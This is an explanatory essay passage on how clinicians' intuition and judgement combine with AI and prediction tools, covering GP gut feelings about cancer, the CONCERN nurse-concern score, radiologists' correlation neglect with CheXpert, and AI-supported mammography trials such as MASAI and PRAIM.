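Family doctors have a similar sense that something is wrong with a patient, without any specific sign of what, and they often call it a gut feeling. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on these feelings from several European countries. Doctors said they reacted to how a patient sat or spoke, or to a change from how the patient usually looked. One described seeing a "magnolia colour" in patients as they came through the door.

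Four of the studies counted later cancer diagnoses. In their pooled results, the odds of cancer were about four times as high when the doctor had reported a gut feeling (odds ratio 4.24, 95 per cent interval 2.26 to 7.94).

| Doctor's impression | Patients | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 3,155 | 199 | 6.3% |
| No gut feeling | 14,265 | 249 | 1.7% |

For every cancer that a doctor sensed, there were about 15 false alarms, and doctors had no such feeling about more than half of the patients with cancer. In a Spanish study of 155 doctors and 1,487 patients, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, doctors felt alarm in 22 per cent of consultations, and these alarms picked up 59 per cent of the cancers diagnosed within two months.

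The odds ratio may also be too high, because doctors looked harder for cancer when they suspected it. In a Norwegian study in the review, doctors investigated 89.5 per cent of the patients who gave them a gut feeling and 30.6 per cent of the others, so cancers in the second group were more likely to go undetected during the study.

It is also unclear how much information the feeling adds to the symptoms. Unintentional weight loss was among the most common triggers for the feeling, and in earlier research weight loss by itself had an odds ratio of 4.3 for lung cancer, almost the same as for a gut feeling. A doctor could enter weight loss on a form, and software could use it. Friedemann Smith and colleagues leave open whether the feeling is more than recognising a known warning sign.

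Medical records do little to settle this, because some doctors leave gut feelings out of their referral letters, thinking them too slight or expecting a specialist to dismiss them. Some told interviewers that specialists had rejected a referral based on a gut feeling, and the patient turned out to have cancer. Hindsight affects these stories, since doctors have less reason to remember a rejected referral when the patient was well.

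### Testing for information the algorithm lacks

A doctor might notice an important fact that the algorithm never receives and still be less accurate, because the doctor weighs everything else badly. Comparing their accuracy therefore does not show whether the doctor has information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test for that information separately from accuracy.

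Let *X* be the algorithm's inputs, *Ŷ* the doctor's decision and *Y* what happens to the patient. If the doctor has no useful information beyond *X*, then among patients with the same inputs the decision is unrelated to the outcome:

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

To test this, Alur and colleagues pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then count the errors in the shuffled data. They repeat the shuffling 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the doctors were telling apart patients who looked the same to the algorithm.

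Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors there had to decide whom to admit. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within 30 days.

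| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

A simple cut-off at a score of 1 was more accurate than the doctors and missed hardly any more of the patients in danger. But the test showed that the doctors had information beyond the score's inputs. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

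The result does not show what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves them out and the patient's record may not mention them, but a doctor can ask. That would be contextual information, and adding a tenth item to the checklist would capture it. The test result would be the same if a doctor had instead noticed that a patient looked grey, which is much harder to record on a checklist.

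Admission can also change the outcomes themselves. An admitted patient may get urgent treatment for bleeding that would have stopped unaided at home, which makes the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decided on the treatment, and that readmissions reveal many of the wrong discharges. These points reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### When intuition deserves trust

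Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust such a sense. One school collected evidence of experts' overconfidence and bias, while another studied experts who made good decisions quickly without being able to explain them. Daniel Kahneman, from the first school, and Gary Klein, from the second, set out to map their differences and found that they largely agreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they conclude that an intuition deserves trust when the situation has regular patterns that make it predictable and the person has had a good opportunity to learn them, which requires feedback. How certain the person feels is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

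Ward nurses meet both conditions fairly well. Patients often show signs of trouble for hours before a cardiac arrest, and a nurse who suspects trouble usually finds out within a shift or two whether the suspicion was right. Experience seems to help, as we would expect if nurses learn from feedback. In the Mayo study, reviewers confirmed 68 per cent of the alarms from nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 per cent of those from nurses with more experience. The risk of transfer also rose with the nurse's rating of how worried they were, though researchers needed a record of outcomes to establish this.

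Family doctors have a harder time learning to sense cancer. Fewer than 3 in 100 patients in the pooled studies had it, the diagnosis comes weeks or months later, and a patient whose cancer the doctor missed may go elsewhere. Even so, a Dutch study in Friedemann Smith and colleagues' review found that experienced doctors' gut feelings were more often right. When doctors with more than 15 years in practice referred someone on a gut feeling, 43 per cent of the patients had a cancer diagnosis within three months, compared with 26 per cent for less experienced doctors. The study involved only 59 doctors, and long-serving doctors may simply know their patients better.

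Emergency doctors may find out that they wrongly sent a patient home when the patient comes back in an ambulance, but they may never hear that an admission was unnecessary. That could be part of the reason they admitted 86 per cent of the patients with bleeding when only about 42 per cent later had a bad outcome.

### Turning nurses' concern into a warning score

A nurse's well-founded worry doesn't help the patient if nobody acts on it. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes how nurses struggle to justify their concern to colleagues when the vital signs still look normal. A system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) avoids this problem by inferring nurses' concern from what they do.

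A worried nurse checks on a patient more often, and each check leaves a timestamped entry in the electronic record. CONCERN's machine-learning model uses the frequency and timing of these entries to calculate an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see, so the nurse does not have to put the worry into words. This reverses the usual division of labour, because the nurse does the perceiving and the model infers from the nurse's behaviour that something may be wrong.

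Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University led a year-long trial of about 60,000 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Her team randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units and 0.95 per cent in the usual-care units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower in the CONCERN units.

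The other results are less clear. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that CONCERN had shortened the average stay by more than half a day. The original estimate was a reduction of 11.2 per cent, but the researchers published a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected reduction as 4 per cent (interval 1 to 7).

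Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25 per cent. *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, from CU Anschutz, the university of one of the researchers, presents this as a sign that patients got help in time. That is plausible, given the fall in deaths, but the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unplanned transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Whatever the reason for the rise, it increases demand for intensive care. Peter Liu, who summarised the trial for other physicians, advised hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting CONCERN.

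Because the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, it cannot show that the data on nurses' behaviour made the difference. A score built from vital signs and displayed just as prominently might have helped as well. Other trials give little reason to expect this, but they are too small to rule it out. When Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials on ordinary wards, warning systems based on predictive models had an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31. For continuous monitoring of vital signs, the odds ratio was 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29). Both intervals include a large benefit and some harm. CONCERN was not included because its trial mixed ordinary wards with intensive care.

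A score based on nurses' behaviour can also distort itself by changing that behaviour. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns of feedback loops in models that use clinicians' actions, such as checks of vital signs. A high score might lead nurses to check a patient more often, and the extra checks would raise the score again. It would be more dangerous if a low score reassured nurses and they visited less, because fewer checks would keep the score low while the patient got worse.

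### What sensors could record

Sensors could detect some of what nurses notice. A wearable device can measure much of breathing, circulation and temperature, which are three of the nine DENWIS indicators. Software can compare a patient's recovery with the expected course, and patients can report pain or feeling unwell on a tablet if they are alert enough and willing to. A patient's mental state is harder to judge, because that may take a conversation and some idea of how the patient was the day before.

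*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical patients wearing wireless sensors, found that a checklist of nurses' worries still helped to identify patients with complications. It recommends routine nurse assessments alongside the sensors. Nurses were often worried because the patient had reported feeling worse, so much of their advantage can come from asking patients how they feel.

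Family doctors rely more on knowing what is normal for a particular person. A camera could measure a patient's colour, but it would need pictures from earlier years to detect a change that a doctor who has known the patient for years sees at once. Existing cancer prediction models rarely include even the doctor's description of the change, because they use coded entries and leave out the free text, where doctors are more likely to mention such changes.

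Recording a person's judgement is much easier than replacing it. The Mayo nurses recorded theirs as a number from 0 to 4, which any algorithm could use, but somebody still has to look at the patient to produce each new number. A hospital could adapt Alur and colleagues' test to measure how much that visit adds to sensor readings and records. It would pair patients whose readings and records were the same, and check whether nurses had worried more about the patient in each pair who later deteriorated.

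## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

Radiologists often work remotely and never meet the patients whose scans they read. Anything they know that an AI doesn't must come from the image, their training or the patient's records, and researchers can control who sees the image and the records. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used this control to study whether 227 professional radiologists have useful information that an AI lacks, and whether they combine it well with the AI's.

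### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient they estimated the probability of a range of findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

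Agarwal and colleagues showed every radiologist the X-ray and varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, which a Stanford team trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each finding. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can distinguish between diagnoses when the image can't. For example, a cloudy patch is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they don't.

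Many of these findings have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to read every X-ray together with the patient's history. The researchers averaged the five specialists' probabilities for each finding and counted the finding as present if the average was above 50 per cent. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

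Every radiologist worked under all four conditions, in one of three arrangements. Giving the AI to half the radiologists and comparing the two groups would have been simpler, but a fair comparison would have needed a great many radiologists, because they vary widely in skill, and they are expensive to hire. It also couldn't have shown how a prediction changed one radiologist's view of one patient.

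| Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Each patient once, 15 under each condition | No patient read both with and without AI |
| 33 | 60 | Each patient under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember earlier sessions |
| 35 | 50 | Each patient first without AI, then with it | A second look might help by itself |

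The three arrangements gave similar results. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so memory doesn't seem to have been a problem. They agreed with the panel as often as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for Stanford did, which suggests they took the task seriously.

### What the AI and the history changed

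The AI alone had an area under the curve of 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best possible combination of a radiologist's probability and the AI's would have reached 0.88, an improvement on the AI alone.

The table shows how the radiologists used the extra information. Distances from the panel's judgement run from 0 to 1. For example, a radiologist who puts the probability of a finding at 30 per cent when the panel counts it as present is 0.70 from the panel.

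| | Distance from the AI's probability | Distance from the panel | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.212 | 0.226 | 154 |
| Change with AI | −0.040 | +0.003 | +6 |
| Change with history | −0.001 | −0.009 | +8 |
| Further change with both | +0.002 | +0.001 | −1 |

The radiologists used the AI, since their answers moved almost a fifth of the way towards its predictions. But their answers got no closer to the panel's (the change was +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004), and they took slightly longer. Having the clinical history reduced their distance from the panel by 4 per cent.

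Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists, converting their probabilities into yes-or-no answers on all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. The radiologists agreed with the panel on 90.09 per cent of answers without the AI and 90.61 per cent with it. On this measure, the AI improved agreement by only about one answer in 200.

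The average effect combines large effects in opposite directions. The AI's help made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20 per cent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. It gave high probabilities too rarely to measure their effect. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made radiologists less accurate when they had been confident, and right, that a finding was absent.

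Someone who used information correctly would not, on average, become less accurate by receiving more of it. They would give an uncertain prediction little weight. The harm therefore suggests that radiologists made a mistake in combining the AI's evidence with their own.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers that radiologists gave for the same patient with and without the AI:

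final odds = *E*ᵇ × *O*ᵈ

Here *O* is the radiologist's own odds that the finding is present, before seeing the AI's prediction. *E* is the strength of the AI's evidence, measured as how many times as likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present as when it is absent. The exponents *b* and *d* are the weights the radiologist puts on each. A perfect reader would set both weights to 1 and count in *E* only what the AI adds to their own evidence.

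The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI a weight of only 0.26, against 0.88 for their own view. They also showed correlation neglect. The formula fitted their answers best when *E* counted all of the AI's evidence as new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist overconfident. In an invented example, one patient in ten has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients, so the odds rise to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives 50 per cent. If it used no other evidence, its prediction adds no information and the probability should stay at 50 per cent. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 9 to 1,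 or 90 per cent.

Giving the AI too little weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by 9^0.26, or about 1.8, and arrives at 64 per cent, which is still too high. But suppose the AI's 50 per cent came from something else, such as a faint patch behind the heart that the radiologist had missed. The two pieces of evidence are then independent and the right answer is 90 per cent, so 64 per cent is much too low. Trusting the AI more would fix the second case but make the first one worse, so the radiologist needs to know how much of the AI's evidence they have already used.

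Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone would not make a radiologist worse off. Someone who weighs their own evidence correctly but the AI's too lightly adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Correlation neglect can move the estimate in the wrong direction. The panel found the two main conditions in about 15 per cent of cases on average, so an AI probability of 30 per cent, which is above that average, looks like evidence that a condition is present. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow should perhaps have expected a higher figure from the AI, in which case 30 per cent is a reason to doubt that the shadow indicates the condition. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

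The next table sorts the readings by what would happen if someone ignored the overlap. Negative numbers mean the AI's help brought the answer closer to the panel's.

| Ignoring the overlap would move the reader | Share of readings | Actual change in distance from panel | Change if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| The right way, but perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
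| The wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The gains in the first row almost exactly offset the losses in the other two, so the AI made no difference on average. The pattern fits correlation neglect well, but the evidence is indirect because nobody observed the radiologists' reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues also had to use machine learning to estimate the correct combination, and they had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

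### How much overlap is too much

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when correlation neglect does enough harm to outweigh the AI's help. In their model, a person and an AI each hold some clues from a common pool. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats all of its clues as new. The average squared error of the person with AI is then

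1/*T* + 2*λA*/*T*², where *T* = *P* + *H* + *A*

*H* and *A* are the amounts of information in the person's clues and the AI's, and *P* is the information both have beforehand, such as how common a disease is. The first term is the error the person would make if all the clues were new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Working alone, the person has an error of 1/(*P* + *H*) and the AI has an error of 1/(*P* + *A*).

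The table gives results calculated from these formulas for a case where *P* and *H* are equal. The numbers are the amount of information the AI has as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps if the person already has less than half of its clues. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, and with a great deal of overlap, the person and AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. If the AI keeps improving and people keep making the same mistake in combining the clues, the AI alone always ends up doing better than the pair. A person who combined the clues perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so in this model that mistake is the only reason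 to leave the person out.

When a doctor and an AI use largely different evidence, their agreement can be very informative. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one examines the patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having it. If both flag it on independent evidence, the chance is 83 per cent.

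The model explains how an informative AI can do harm, but it doesn't describe the radiologists exactly, because the person in the model gives the AI full weight. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real hospital task. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, which would reduce the overlap directly.

### Who should read which X-ray

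Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case once the AI has made its prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. The answer depends on how costly a missed finding is.

For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost of a miss rises, the share of cases that should go to radiologists rises to as much as 51 per cent. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. Dividing the cases to minimise errors would result in fewer errors than unassisted radiologists make and save about $4.90 per patient.

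Most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI, and few to both. When the AI is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who has seen its prediction, and the prediction doesn't save the radiologist any time. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better without seeing its prediction. Dividing cases this way is a form of selective automation, which has been tried on real patients in breast cancer screening.

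If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, and a miss cost $10,000, about 79 per cent of cases would go to a radiologist with AI. The AI would decide the other 21 per cent alone, but only because a radiologist would agree with it anyway. The case for separating radiologists and AI therefore depends on radiologists combining the evidence incorrectly, which training might change.

The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist has to report on the whole image. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew the AI had sent them only the hard cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky examine this issue in a fact-checking experiment.

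### Objections to the experiment

The panel can be wrong, since five specialists looking at the same image can all miss the same tumour. Agarwal and colleagues argue that patients would still benefit from diagnoses closer to the combined opinion of several experts, and for some findings there are few alternatives, since only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged. They also repeated the analysis in other ways, such as using the average answer of the other participants as the standard or including only the cases on which the panel was clear. The AI's average effect then ranged from a slight improvement (−0.006) to a small harm (+0.019), so the finding that it brought no large benefit still holds.

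Two other results depend more on the panel. The AI beat 78 per cent of radiologists when the panel set the standard, but only 61 per cent on the clear cases, and 43 per cent when the standard was the other participants' average answer when they had the history. The other result, the benefit of clinical history, disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. The panel had read the history, so radiologists who read it too might be expected to agree with the panel more. The history probably does make doctors more accurate, because it contains relevant facts, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much.

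CheXpert dates from 2019, and newer models are likely to be more accurate. A better model would presumably make fewer middling predictions, which should reduce the harm they cause. But it would not stop radiologists from counting the same shadow twice, and in Amin and colleagues' model, a stronger AI working from the same images mainly strengthens the case for letting it decide alone.

Participants had little training with the AI. They read about its accuracy, saw its predictions for 50 example patients and had to pass a short test on how it worked. About 60 per cent had used some AI tool for radiology before. Only 16 per cent thought this one inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't explain why they gave it so little weight. Radiologists who read the same patients in four sessions used the AI no better in the last session than in the first, but they might need months of feedback on when the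 AI was right to learn to use it better.

A hospital study suggests that radiologists change how much weight they give an AI as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to find blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully; the data don't show which. Patients' death rates hardly changed.

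Martin reports that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in that match. This may be a clue that training should teach radiologists to judge their own accuracy, though Martin cautions that the finding is only an association.

The most serious objection is that the clinical history, which consists of notes and numbers, is contextual information, not evidence of embodied judgement. Agarwal and colleagues kept it from the AI because privacy rules made it hard to collect enough for training, but a hospital could give it to a newer AI that reads text. Radiology Business reported in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* that Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed that AI extract the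 relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist looks at the scan.

An AI that used the patient's history would make more accurate predictions, but it would share more of its evidence with the radiologist. Both changes would strengthen the case for letting the AI decide alone, unless radiologists got better at accounting for the evidence they share with it.

### Hinton's forecast

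In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 per cent. In May 2026, 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

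Radiologists' pay has also risen. Estimates of their average pay in 2025 range from $520,000 to $571,000. Even the lower figure, which Inside Story quotes from an article by Deena Mousa, is 48 per cent higher than in 2015. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

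Workload has grown faster than the number of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25 per cent rise in caseloads between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI has made scans quicker and cheaper to produce. Some tools save radiologists time. Rad AI, whose software drafts the conclusions of reports, says it saves them close to an hour per shift. But Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist quoted in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), compares medical AI to the first self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as ordinary cars.

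Hinton was plainly wrong that hospitals would no longer need new radiologists. He said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and the evidence on that narrower claim is more mixed. A model from 2019 already agreed with a specialist panel more closely than most radiologists did. Job figures can't settle the narrower claim, because hospitals would still need radiologists even if AI read every image better. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

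## Breast cancer screening in which AI sorts the images

Agarwal and colleagues used past X-rays to work out which cases an AI should decide alone and which should go to a radiologist. Breast cancer screening programmes have tried related schemes on hundreds of thousands of women. These schemes suit screening because radiologists read many mammograms (breast X-rays), nearly all of them normal. In southern Sweden, ordinary screening finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women.

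European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries don't have enough radiologists to sustain double reading. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the UK has 30 per cent fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and the gap may reach 40 per cent by 2028.

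### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading without AI.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The table shows the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group (the software failed to score a few).

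| AI score | Share of women | Radiologists | AI marks suspicious areas | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | No | 6 in 30,464 women |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Yes | 30 in 6,351 women |
| 10 | 7% | Two | Yes | 208 in 2,875 women |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first looked at the images without the AI's marks and then turned the marks on. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. They were instructed to recall any woman whose score was in the top 1 per cent unless the alarm was obviously false, but a radiologist always made the final decision.

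Showing radiologists the score first makes automation bias more likely, and Lång and colleagues chose this order deliberately. They hoped a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women, and a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer.

The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results.

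### More cancers found with fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

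| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The number of false alarms hardly changed.

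An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years, for women who have had their last screening). These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they show what happened to women after a normal result.

Gommers and colleagues tested whether the AI-supported method was non-inferior to the old one, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20 per cent more interval cancers, an increase they would accept in exchange for the saved work. With 93 interval cancers in the control group, that would be about 19 more. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed.

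The whole range would have had to be below 1 to show that AI-supported screening was better. The data are consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in interval cancers to an 18 per cent increase. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as 82 against 93 would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.41).

The statistical evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger (*p* = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) in the AI group. Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. With 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Any harmless cancers among the extra ones therefore also increase sensitivity.

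Many interval cancers are invisible at the earlier screening, which may help explain why finding 29 per cent more cancers reduced interval cancers by only about 12 per cent, if at all. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69 per cent of them, radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight.

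Better software may not change this quickly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of the interval cancers.

### The missing comparison with AI alone

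MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it shows that AI augmented a screening programme. It can't show complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

In the early results, an AI working alone would have recalled 2,875 of the first 40,000 women if it had recalled everyone with a score of 10. The radiologists recalled 861 women and found 244 cancers, only 208 of them in women with a score of 10. They recalled just 39 per cent of the women with the top 1 per cent of scores. This suggests that they prevented many false alarms, but nobody investigated the women they did not recall, some of whom may have had cancer. An AI with a different cut-off might also have done better.

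Evidence on AI alone comes from stored images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. Overall, the AI did at least as well as one radiologist. It detected 54.1 per cent of cancers, while the first human reader had detected 43.7 per cent. (Both figures are lower than MASAI's, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more cancers found later.) The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 per cent against 95.2, which means about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

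MASAI also had no group with a single radiologist and no AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which programmes added AI to a single reading in other ways and found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers. They suggest that MASAI did better either because its software was different or because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading.

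### PRAIM and newer trials

Germany's PRAIM study included more women but provides weaker evidence because it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use viewing software with AI.

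The software labelled the least suspicious 57 per cent of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, it used what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. The radiologist read the mammogram without help, and an alert appeared only if they judged it normal. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes a person commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Only the alerts worked this way, because radiologists could see the "normal" labels in the list of cases before opening an image.

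Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that the radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the other reader of the same mammogram might have caught some. The radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only further follow-up can show how often they were right to do so. They also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had labelled normal.

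After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.7, a rise of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls did not increase. Much of this result depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. This put more of the women with cancer in the comparison group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for it.

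They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower.

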